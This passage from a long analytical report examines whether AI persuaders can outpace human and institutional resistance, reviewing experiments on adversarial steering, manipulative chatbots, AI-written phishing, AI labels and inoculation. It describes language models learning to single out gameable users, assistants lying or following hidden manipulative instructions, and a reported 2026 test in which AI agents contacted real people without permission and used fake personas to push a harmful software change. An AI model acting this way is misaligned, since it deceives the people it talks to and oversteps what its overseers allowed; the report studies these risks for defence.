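In a conversation, the persuader can ask people for their reasons instead of guessing them from a profile. The survey describes an experiment in which GPT-4 talked with each participant about a conspiracy theory they believed and addressed their own version of it. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. A persuader can hardly answer someone's particular evidence without knowing what it is, so the tailoring probably helped, although this figure doesn't measure how much.

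Ordinary conversations are too short for a closed-loop persuader to experiment on a single voter, trying statistics, then a story, and keeping whatever works. If statistics moved her 5 points more than stories, and her ratings varied randomly by 15 points from one attempt to the next, the system would need about 140 attempts with each approach to detect the difference reliably. Even if her ratings varied by only 5 points, it would need about 16 of each. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with the AI averaged 6.5 turns.

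So a system has to learn beforehand how people tend to respond, then use the voter's few replies to work out what she is like. Researchers have done this with people playing simple games.

### Steering people's choices in a game

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that steers people's choices without saying anything to them. In their main game, a player repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and one on the right, then sees a smiley face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the system, which the researchers call the adversary, secretly decides whether each square would earn a reward.

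The adversary tries to make the player choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square during the game, so it can't just pay for the target and never for the other. The researchers built and tested it in four steps:

1. They took the recorded choices of 484 people who had played the game in an earlier study, with no adversary.
2. They fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict each player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. For every choice, the network received a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability it had given to what the player actually did. A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3, so training pushed the network towards realistic predictions.
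3. They froze this network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary earned a point whenever the network chose the target. It could see the network's memory, how far the game had gone and how many rewards it had already placed.
4. They tested the adversary on 157 new people. The network now made no choices. It followed each player's choices and updated its memory, which the adversary used to place the next rewards.

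The new players chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that the equal number of rewards on the two squares might suggest. The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the network, so about three quarters of the predicted bias carried over to real people.

The adversary did this by controlling which rewards players saw. In simulations, it usually rewarded the target several times at the start, until the player settled on it. It then placed rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, which used up those rewards without the player seeing them. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary waited for that try and placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

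The adversary could in principle have learned all this by playing against people, but Dezfouli and colleagues considered that unfeasible because people respond slowly and the training needs a very large number of examples. They tried 18 combinations of settings and trained each for up to 900,000 steps. At one human choice per step, a single combination would have needed up to 9,000 people making 100 choices each, and all 18 would have needed up to 162,000 people. By using a model of people instead, they needed only the 484 existing records for training.

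This is probably the best example of a system training at machine speed instead of waiting for slow human feedback. People supplied the data once, and the adversary then trained as fast as the computer allowed. The model was also small, with ten memory cells, according to the paper's supplementary information.

The method depends on the model of human players being accurate in situations that people had not faced when the researchers collected the data. An adversary looks for unusual sequences of rewards, where the model's predictions are least reliable. Adversaries also did poorly against a kind of learner they had not been trained on. One trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of human players to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and one trained against the human model got the algorithm to choose it only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained on a badly wrong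 model of people might do little better than this against real people.

The published comparison is with the 50% baseline, so it shows that a closed-loop system can steer people. Measuring how much of the 20-point bias came from reacting to each player would require a comparison with one fixed schedule of rewards for everybody.

### Attention and trust

In a second task, the adversary did not adapt to individuals. People had to press the space bar whenever a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The common symbol appeared in 90% of the 350 trials, and the adversary could choose only which trials showed the rare one. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a model fitted to 770 people, then tested it on 139 others without giving it their responses.

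The new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out, probably because a cluster would have put players on alert. It exploited a weakness that people share, without using a profile of the individual or feedback from them.

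The third task was closer to persuasion because the adversary had to win people's trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units and could invest any part of them with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to give back. For example, if the player invested 10 units, the partner received 30 and could return 10 to leave both with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to act as the partner, using a model fitted to 232 people whose partner had made random repayments. The adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than the random partner had. The other adversary was trained to equalise earnings, and with 155 new people it left a smaller gap between the two sides than either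 the random partner or the first adversary had. The same method can therefore be used to treat people fairly or to exploit them, depending on the goal its designers choose.

### Who is easiest to steer?

In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how adversaries change people's behaviour in the two-square game and the space-bar task. They used even smaller networks, with four memory units, and looked for attractors, the states that a player's preference drifts towards when the same thing keeps happening.

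In the two-square game, the attractor for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these values are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, the probability of choosing the target square rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond to later rewards and disappointments, rather than just pushing them one choice at a time. Someone who has come to favour the target may keep choosing it through a run of sad faces.

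The researchers also report that players' attractors before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. That leaves about 64% of the variation between players unexplained. Part of the correlation may also be a statistical by-product, because an error in measuring where a player starts shifts the measured change in the opposite direction. The roughly 36% of players who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. The researchers propose checking apps' records for similar shifts, but they would first have to show that the pattern holds outside two laboratory games.

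*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how a language model might learn to find susceptible people without anyone intending it. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging them to give in.

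Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by cues in the users' background descriptions, and the result held even when the descriptions did not directly call users gullible.

A simple calculation shows why training produces this behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Encouragement scores +1 with them and −1 with everyone else, while good advice scores 0 with them and +1 with everyone else. Encouraging all users then averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and giving them all good advice averages 0.98. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest good advice averages 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, so training favours singling out the gameable users, even though this adds only 0.02 to the average.

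Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change in the model when 2% of its training users were gameable. The small average effects of personalisation could likewise hide large effects on a few susceptible voters, although there is no evidence of this in the political experiments.

However, the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful encouragement. The therapy conversations also had only one exchange, so the model learned across many users during training, not from one person during a conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten exchanges, training became too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much.

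### Advice from an adversary

Two other experiments used real people and gave the machine control over advice rather than rewards. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to those who were right. The assistant was 75% accurate for the first ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score.

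It had to save its lies for moments when they would do most damage, because each one could cost it some trust. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the team member who had been most accurate so far. To decide when to lie, it used one of two models of how trust changes. The simpler model counted successes and failures, so that average trust before comparing teammates was:

(1 + w_s × successes) / (2 + w_s × successes + w_f × failures)

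The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly each success or failure counts. If both are 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has a trust score of 8/12, or 0.67. If failures count three times as much, its score is 8/18, or 0.44. The other model was a neural network that learned from the teams' behaviour and did not have to follow this formula.

The network predicted trust better and made the assistant a more effective adversary. Scores fell significantly under its attack (P < 0.01), while the fall under the simpler model could have been chance (P = 0.12). But the researchers compared later rounds with earlier ones and had no teams whose assistant stayed honest throughout, so some of the fall may have come from tiredness or harder questions. Teams learned to distrust the assistant, though Musaffar and colleagues say this happened only after it had done significant harm.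 The assistant also relied on learning the correct answer after every round, which a campaign can't do with most political arguments.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to ordinary conversation in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to imagine situations such as buying a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o, and rated them again. The first version was meant to help. The second had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instruction plus a list of known manipulation tactics.

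In the purchasing scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the manipulative version and 60% with the version that also had the list of tactics. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28% and 36%. In the emotional scenarios, the rate was 42% with both manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics therefore made no clear difference to how often people switched.

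The experiment doesn't show that personalisation made the AI persuasive, because all three versions had access to people's personality scores. The choices were also hypothetical, and the products had no brand names, so people had little information beyond a short description and the AI's advice. People spending their own money might check reviews. Still, the hidden instruction clearly mattered, and most people rated the manipulative versions as helpful.

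### From games to beliefs

These experiments show that machines can exploit regular patterns in people's behaviour, but most gave the machine powers that a persuader doesn't have. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary decided which choices would be rewarded. A player who saw the left square rewarded more often had a sensible reason to choose it, and no earlier opinion to give up. A campaign's chatbot can't reward a voter with shorter hospital waiting times whenever she leans towards its candidate. It has to change her mind with words, and she may have supported the other party for thirty years.

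The adversary also received much better feedback than a chatbot does. After every move in the two-square game, it observed a choice, which was exactly the behaviour it was meant to influence. A voter who writes "fair point" to a chatbot may be changing her mind or politely ending the chat. The adversary had only four possible moves, since each square could either carry a reward or not, while a chatbot must choose among countless replies. A very small model could therefore be good enough for the game, but simulated voters are still poor at predicting how particular people will respond.

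The transfer is more plausible where a system already controls what people see or earn. A shopping app can time its discounts, and a social media platform can select which posts to show after someone loses interest. Both can observe thousands of actions by the same person. With that record, they could more easily shape a habit, such as opening the app every evening, than change a considered belief about health policy. An assistant that people consult for advice has less control, but it can still praise some options and leave out some drawbacks.

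The closed-loop experiments show that a machine that adapts to people can steer them. None of the experiments put a person in the adversary's role, so they don't show that the machine would do this better than a skilled human with the same control over rewards or advice. People also adapt to their targets. Con artists repay small debts before disappearing with a large one, and a good canvasser can notice that a voter has stopped listening before she says so.

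## Can people and institutions adapt fast enough to resist?

The players in the two-square game did not know that anyone was steering them. A voter who chats with a campaign's system may well suspect that it is trying to steer her, and if she catches it exaggerating once, she will probably read its next message more critically. The argument from speed therefore holds only if people like her, and the institutions that protect them, adapt more slowly than the machine does.

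### How people decide whom to believe

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues gave the name "epistemic vigilance" to the mental checks people use to judge whether to believe a source and its message. They argued on evolutionary grounds that communication could hardly have lasted without such checks. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by lying, and listeners would do better to ignore them. People check whether the speaker is competent and means well, and they compare the message with what they already believe.

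Hugo Mercier, one of the six, extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He thinks people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information, and that most propaganda and advertising fail unless they tell people what they were already inclined to believe.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian raised probably the most serious objection. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people distinguish lies from truth with an average accuracy of 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Michaelian concluded that communication works mainly because speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance adds little. Sperber replied that speakers are honest because listeners are vigilant. Even if a lie works at first, people stop trusting the liar when they find out.

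Sperber's reply is convincing for neighbours and colleagues, but much weaker for an AI system that speaks through a disposable account, which has no reputation to lose. People were also poor at checking the message itself in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where they could barely tell when they were hearing false claims.

In Mercier's theory, vigilance also lets good arguments through. He argues that people change their minds more readily in discussion than after a broadcast, because the speaker can answer their doubts. A chatbot offers that kind of discussion to everyone. So even if he is right about propaganda, his theory gives little reason to expect people to strongly resist a system that answers objections with apparently sound reasons.

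### Recognising a sales tactic

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a more specific kind of resistance in 1994. Under their persuasion knowledge model, people learn throughout their lives how advertisers and salespeople work, and once they recognise something as a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, someone who would enjoy a compliment from a friend might take the same compliment from a coat salesman as a reason to check the price.

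Some people are put off by urgent wording in scam messages. Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, showed 25 people text messages designed to make them click a link, and asked what made each one convincing or not. Of the eight people who mentioned urgent wording, two said it would make them click and six said it put them off. One explained that such messages try to "shut off your logical brain".

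The model's main weakness is that this sort of resistance takes attention. In experiments published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that people whose minds were busy were less likely to see an ulterior motive behind a salesperson's flattery. A voter working through 294 words on hospital funding is also mentally busy. To resist, she also has to recognize that a tactic is being used. Most people have learned to distrust countdown timers and sob stories, but few feel manipulated when given statistics. In the AI experiments, giving people information changed attitudes most.

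### Teaching resistance in advance

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could develop resistance to persuasion much as they develop resistance to disease from a vaccine. In his method, called inoculation, people first see a weak version of an argument along with a rebuttal, so that they are ready to answer the full version. Prebunking is a newer form that often teaches general manipulation techniques, such as false dilemmas, before people encounter them.

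Inoculation works fairly well in experiments. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than untreated people did, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 11 points, not far below the 12.9 that AI systems gained in the 2026 experiments. But in most of these studies the researchers knew which topic the attack would be about, while a public body trying to protect voters would have to guess.

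The effects are smaller outside the laboratory. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported showing short prebunking videos as YouTube advertisements. When asked one question within a day, viewers correctly identified a manipulation technique about 5% more often than people who had not seen the video. In an earlier study led by Rakoen Maertens, the benefit of an online game about fake news faded within two months, but it lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, probably because the tests served as practice.

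Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with such games in 2023 and found a more basic problem. Roughly speaking, the games had made players more suspicious of all headlines without making them better at telling true from false. Suppose a player believes eight out of ten true headlines and four out of ten false ones before the game, and six and two afterwards. A researcher who counts only the false headlines will report that the player's errors have halved, even though the player also believes fewer true headlines. General suspicion protects a voter from a dishonest campaign, but it also makes her less likely to believe an accurate warning that her local hospital is about to close.

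### What phishing shows about training

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away private information. They are a useful test of resistance because researchers can record what people do, and because employers have spent years training staff to recognise them.

Phishing training has achieved little. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained ones, and many people closed the training page almost at once. Experts still disagree about whether such programmes are worth running, and Dawkins and Haney (2026) set out to collect their views in *Beyond the Click*.

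It may also be hard to tell people what to look for. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 warning signs of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. About 7% clicked, and preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest that the type of warning sign made no difference to who clicked. People may do worse outside the workplace. In *When trust overrides caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues sent realistic personalised messages to 41 members of the public, and 65% of the younger adults and 90% of those over 65 typed personal details into a fake website. Those percentages are rough because each group had only about 20 people.

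Language models make it cheap to write a different message for every target. The experiments disagree about how well these messages work compared with those by people:

| Study | People | Generic message | Personalised by AI | Personalised by a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
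| Francia and colleagues | 25 | not tested | 28% | 21% |

The largest of the three studies, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), was a field experiment at a university. It used freely available models and information from a simple web search, so its 10% figure is probably a low estimate of what AI can do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) found that AI matched human experts, but its sample was much smaller.

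The press overstated the findings of the study by Francia and colleagues at Brigham Young University. Students who had studied phishing wrote the human messages, with 15 minutes to write up to four, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each target ranked six messages of each kind and marked the point above which they would click, so the percentages reflect what people said they would do. The difference between 28% and 21% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.182). KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that AI matched or beat humans "80% of the time". That figure probably comes from the study's estimate of an 80.3% probability that AI messages do better by any amount, however small.

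The more solid result is that targets correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written a message only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Previous experience of phishing did not clearly help. People who plan to be more careful with machine-written messages will therefore have trouble identifying them.

Cost may matter more than quality. Czybik and colleagues estimate that personalising an email costs about three cents, so at a 10% click rate an attacker pays about 30 cents per click. If a person earning $20 an hour spent 15 minutes on each email, a click would cost about $21, even at the higher click rate of 24.2%. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore reach far more victims with the less effective emails.

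### Does it help to say that a machine wrote it?

If people can't recognise AI messages, governments could require labels. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group's label said an expert AI model had written the message, another's said a human policy expert had, and a third group saw no label.

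Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made almost no difference. Messages with the AI label raised support by 0.1 points more than unlabelled ones, with an interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more, so the label removed at most about a fifth of the effect. People had noticed the label, and nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it. Of the five characteristics examined, only age mattered. Older people were moved about 3 points less by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label.

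Earlier evidence looked more favourable to labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI. But Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, which is a better guide to what labels would do than how persuasive people judge the arguments to be.

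Their experiment also has limits, because they chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the label called the model an "expert", which may have reassured some readers. An "AI-written" label also does not reveal motive. Persuasion knowledge depends on recognizing that someone wants something, and "written by AI" could describe a campaign's sales pitch or a neutral summary. A label that named the sponsor might work better, although the pop-up warnings about microtargeting that Carrella and colleagues tested did not remove the advantage of tailored ads.

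### Learning against an opponent that also learns

People can learn from their own losses as well as from warnings and labels. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues measured how well people do this against different computer opponents in *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds.

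In their game, 304 people each played 50 rounds. In every round a player could pick one of five boxes or pass. The computer had secretly put traps in some of the boxes. A safe box earned points and a trapped one cost points, and players learned only the result of their own choice. There were three kinds of opponent:

| Opponent | How it placed traps | Players' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | In the same two boxes every round | 612 |
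| Random | By chance, with odds that never changed | 248 |
| Adaptive | Mostly where it had caught the player before, while sometimes trying other boxes | 173 |

Players did very well against the fixed opponent, scoring 612 of a possible 750 points. Against the random one, always choosing the same high-reward, low-risk box would have earned about 447 points, but most people never settled on it. The adaptive opponent was harder still. Players kept switching boxes until the end, which is sensible against an opponent that learns, but they never seemed to work out how it was learning.

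Simple computer strategies averaged between 265 and 332 points against the same adaptive opponent. One of them, which only repeated a choice that had won and switched to another box after a loss, scored 292, far more than the average person. A basic tool could therefore have saved people some of the points they lost.

The adaptive opponent's advantage over the random one became clear only after at least 20 rounds. A single chat may be too short for this kind of learning, but an assistant that someone uses every day would have plenty of rounds. Gutierrez and colleagues' opponent also had no model of human psychology, so an opponent trained on people's choices, like Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, might do better.

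All the players saw their score after every round, and feedback of this kind also helped the coached debaters. A voter who believes an invented statistic gets none.

### A race between two cycles

Whether resistance keeps up depends on the pace of both sides. A simple model makes this explicit, although it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose the persuader gains *g* percentage points in each cycle of *T* days, and resistance takes away *r* points in each cycle of *U* days. The persuader pulls ahead if

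g/T > r/U

Say that voters, journalists and platforms together need 30 days to recognise a new approach, and that their doing so cuts its effect by 3 pp. Resistance then grows by 3/30 = 0.1 pp a day. The persuader's pace depends on where its feedback comes from:

| Feedback signal | g (pp) | T (days) | g/T (pp a day) | Who pulls ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings right after a message | 2.0 | 10 | 0.2 | Persuader |
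| Ratings a month later | 2.0 | 40 | 0.05 | Resistance |
| Votes, with an election every two years | 2.0 | 730 | 0.003 | Resistance |
| Simulated voters | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Persuader |

When human feedback sets *T*, the persuader wins only if it can learn from quick ratings, because a campaign that waits for better evidence falls behind. But quick ratings are the least reliable guide to lasting beliefs and votes.

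With simulated voters, the system can run a cycle at any time, but the campaign still has to go back to real people to keep the simulation up to date. The gain per cycle is smaller in the table because only part of what works on a simulation works on people. The simulation also reflects voters as they were when the data was collected. If real voters have since learned to distrust stories about nurses, the simulated ones will still respond to them, and the system will keep refining a message that no longer works.

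In a long contest, simulation lets the persuader gain more between live tests, but the persuader still has to wait for people to respond to those tests. If the campaign spends ten days on a live test that gains 2 pp, then runs five one-day simulated rounds that gain 0.5 pp each, it gains 4.5 pp in 15 days. That is 0.3 pp a day, still three times the pace of resistance in the example. The advantage shrinks if later simulated rounds add less, as they probably would.

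The model leaves out forgetting, though the results on prebunking suggest that some fading is realistic. If half of people's accumulated resistance fades before each new lesson, lessons worth 3 pp each add up to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds 6 pp. The model also leaves out resistance that comes all at once. A voter who closes the chat and blocks the account reduces the system's future effect on her to zero, however persuasive its writing becomes.

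### Defences that don't depend on spotting the trick

Institutions can also make people's safety depend less on seeing through a deceptive message, most simply through verification. According to KSL, the Brigham Young researchers advise people who get an unexpected request to contact the supposed sender at a phone number they already know. This works as well against a perfect forgery as against a clumsy one, because the wording of the message doesn't affect who answers the phone. Verification helps less with political argument, because confirming who sent a message doesn't settle a question such as whether the country should spend more on hospitals.

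When an AI system needs a person's approval, that person can block it by refusing, as happened in a case from 2026. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had contacted real people and organisations without permission during a cyber security test, with 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the volunteer who maintains a piece of shared software to accept a harmful change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

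One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often such attempts would succeed, but the reason this one failed is relevant to the argument from speed. The agent could produce comments far faster than any person could read them, but the change needed the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer could take as long as necessary to decide. Deadlines remove that protection, which is one reason scammers use them.

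Platforms can slow the persuader directly by limiting how many conversations it holds. The ten-day cycle in the race model assumes 10,000 conversations a day. If a platform allowed only 1,000, the same test would take 100 days and the persuader's pace would fall from 0.2 pp a day to 0.02, well below the pace of resistance. The platform could do this without judging whether any message was manipulative, but it would have to recognise that thousands of accounts belonged to one campaign, and it would have no control over chats on the campaign's own website.

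Developers can test models for manipulation before release. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is one attempt to measure harmful manipulation with real participants, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks under its safety framework. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework that April, saying it would address the problem through its rules for users. Such tests can catch a model that manipulates people by default, but they are less suited to iterated optimisation, which happens after release and may involve someone else's reward model. Companies also can't easily stop people from tuning a small open model that is already on their own computers.

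Law is the slowest defence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the act became law in 2024. Legislators could not keep up if they had to write a new rule for every new tactic. Rules about things that seldom change, such as who may run thousands of accounts or who must disclose that they paid for a message, don't need rewriting when the messages change. The AI Act similarly bans AI systems that use any manipulative technique to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But someone still has to prove the harm, which could be very difficult when private conversations shift opinions by a few points.

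### Do defenders gain the same speed?

A bystander, Texas student Sinan Can Demir, helped the maintainer by posting a public warning about the harmful change. The agent's fake personas insisted that he was wrong. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries the Reuters account, reports that he stood his ground and believed he was arguing with a human. He did begin to doubt himself when two accounts contradicted him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He then tested the code and asked Claude, an AI assistant, to help evaluate it, which confirmed that he had been right.

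The agent and the assistant both ran on models made by Anthropic. Both sides could work at machine speed, and the defender had the easier question to answer, because a program's behaviour can show whether it is harmful.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* also tested language models as phishing detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of the first 20 phishing emails, including some that had fooled people. A larger test had 363 phishing emails but only 18 legitimate ones, too few to show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Even with a perfect score on those 18, it could still wrongly flag about one in seven legitimate emails, and most office workers would switch off a filter that did that.

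Political claims are harder to check, though an assistant could still do much of the checking. Suppose a campaign's chatbot makes 37 claims about hospitals and six are false. An assistant that caught 90% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones would show the voter about eight warnings, five of them correct. She could read those in a minute or two, whereas checking all 37 claims herself might take all evening. The assistant would catch less if the chatbot relied on true claims and left out facts that hurt its candidate. A rival campaign has a reason to supply the missing facts, so it may be a better check on omissions than a list of errors.

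Defenders can also pool what they notice, which an individual target can't do. In the Walmart study, almost 17% of employees reported the fake email, more than twice as many as clicked. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of 20 recipients will report it is 1 − 0.83²⁰, or about 98%, and a security team can then delete the message for everyone. This only works if everyone gets roughly the same message. When a system writes each person a different one, one employee's report may not help anyone identify the emails sent to others. Private conversations with a chatbot leave even less for other people to find.

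The persuader also usually learns more from each attempt, because it can see at once whether someone clicked, while the defender never hears about a trick that nobody noticed. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier research in which one model kept rewriting its messages until a second model no longer flagged them as suspicious. A persuader can therefore practise at machine speed against a filter that is open to everyone. The filter's owners can make this harder by limiting queries and changing the filter often.

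Finally, an assistant protects only the people who use one. Demir asked for a second opinion because he was already suspicious. A voter who finds a chatbot helpful and well informed has no particular reason to ask another system about it, so her assistant would have to check the chatbot's claims without being asked. The company that provided the assistant would then decide which claims deserved a warning, and she would have to trust that company about as much as she now trusts the chatbot.

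## What limits persuasion, however fast the persuader?

Even a voter who has no assistant to check a chatbot's claims has some protection, because she can read only so much, already has opinions, and may never open the chat. The Stanford sociologist Robb Willer, who studies AI persuasion, thinks people are nearer the ceiling of persuadability than the floor, because others have been practising on them for thousands of years. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, reports his view. If he is right, the argument from speed fails at its last premise, because a faster persuader would reach the ceiling sooner but not raise it.

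### How much more could a reader take in?

In the 2026 experiments, each doubling of the number of claims seemed to add the same amount of persuasion. If that pattern continues, the AI systems would have to go from 37 claims in a conversation to about 114, or 25 minutes of reading, to gain another 4.2 percentage points. The next 4.2 points would require about 350 claims and an hour and a quarter of reading, and the 4.2 after that about 1,100 claims and four hours.

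These figures are extrapolations, and they change a lot with the starting point. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that coached debaters made only four or five. They still did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12, so something besides the number of claims must have helped them. The full-speed AI took eight times as many claims as the coached debaters to beat them by 4.1 points. If another 4.1 points took another eightfold increase, the AI would need about 300 claims, which would take more than an hour to read.

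The AI could also use fewer words per claim. The slowed systems used about 29, while the unconstrained ones used about 51. At 29 words each, 114 claims would take only 14 minutes to read, though a reader might not absorb that much dense text. The calculation suggests that returns diminish, but nobody appears to have tested conversations with that many claims, so we don't know where returns stop.

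People also have less room to move once they mostly agree. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Still, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Those figures include some people who would have changed their answer anyway, but they suggest that a single conversation can change some people's views by more than a small amount.

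### A prosecutor who has to tell the truth

Economic theory implies a stricter limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and she convicts only if the evidence raises that to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he chose, and he must report the result truthfully.

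If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone when there is no investigation and convicts only the 30 when the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions.

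No honest investigation can do better. Honest evidence that raises suspicion of some defendants has to lower it for others, so the judge's beliefs across all the cases must still average 30%. If she convicts a share *p* of the defendants, and each conviction takes a belief of at least 50%, then

0.5 × *p* ≤ 0.3, so *p* ≤ 0.6

Speed doesn't help the prosecutor. He could run a thousand tests in a second and choose each one based on the last result, but together they would count as one investigation, with the same 60% limit.

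The same reasoning applies to voters. Suppose voters will back a candidate if they think he is at least 50% likely to shorten hospital waiting times. If they now put the chance at 30%, an honest campaign can win at most 60% of them. That limit falls to 20% if they start at 10%, and rises to 90% if they start at 45%. It therefore protects firm sceptics far better than waverers, whom campaigns mostly target.

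The prosecutor gains only because the judge convicts once her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. If she instead set sentences in proportion to that belief, the total punishment would be the same whatever he investigated, because his investigation can't change her average belief. Attitude ratings on a 0–100 scale are more like those sentences than like verdicts. A persuader facing ideal judges with accurate starting beliefs could not have raised the average rating, yet the AI systems raised it by about 13 points.

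Real targets differ from the judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, can rely on his report, and updates her beliefs by the laws of probability. A voter usually doesn't know what a campaign has told its chatbot to leave out. In the 2026 experiments, targets also weighed false claims about as heavily as true ones, and the protection that the theorem describes doesn't extend to anyone who does that. In one conversation that Huxiu recounts, Claude made many inaccurate claims, and a 45-year-old British woman's rating of her support for harsher penalties for disruptive protesters rose from 0 to 84.7. Her case is extreme, and her rating expressed a preference rather than a probability, but the model does not account for targets like her.

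*Bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion in which an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, includes the more basic objection that in most real cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, but a view on health spending doesn't depend on a single fact that evidence could settle.

### Convincing people of conspiracy theories

If people could tell good evidence from bad, persuaders with the truth on their side would have an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. They then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

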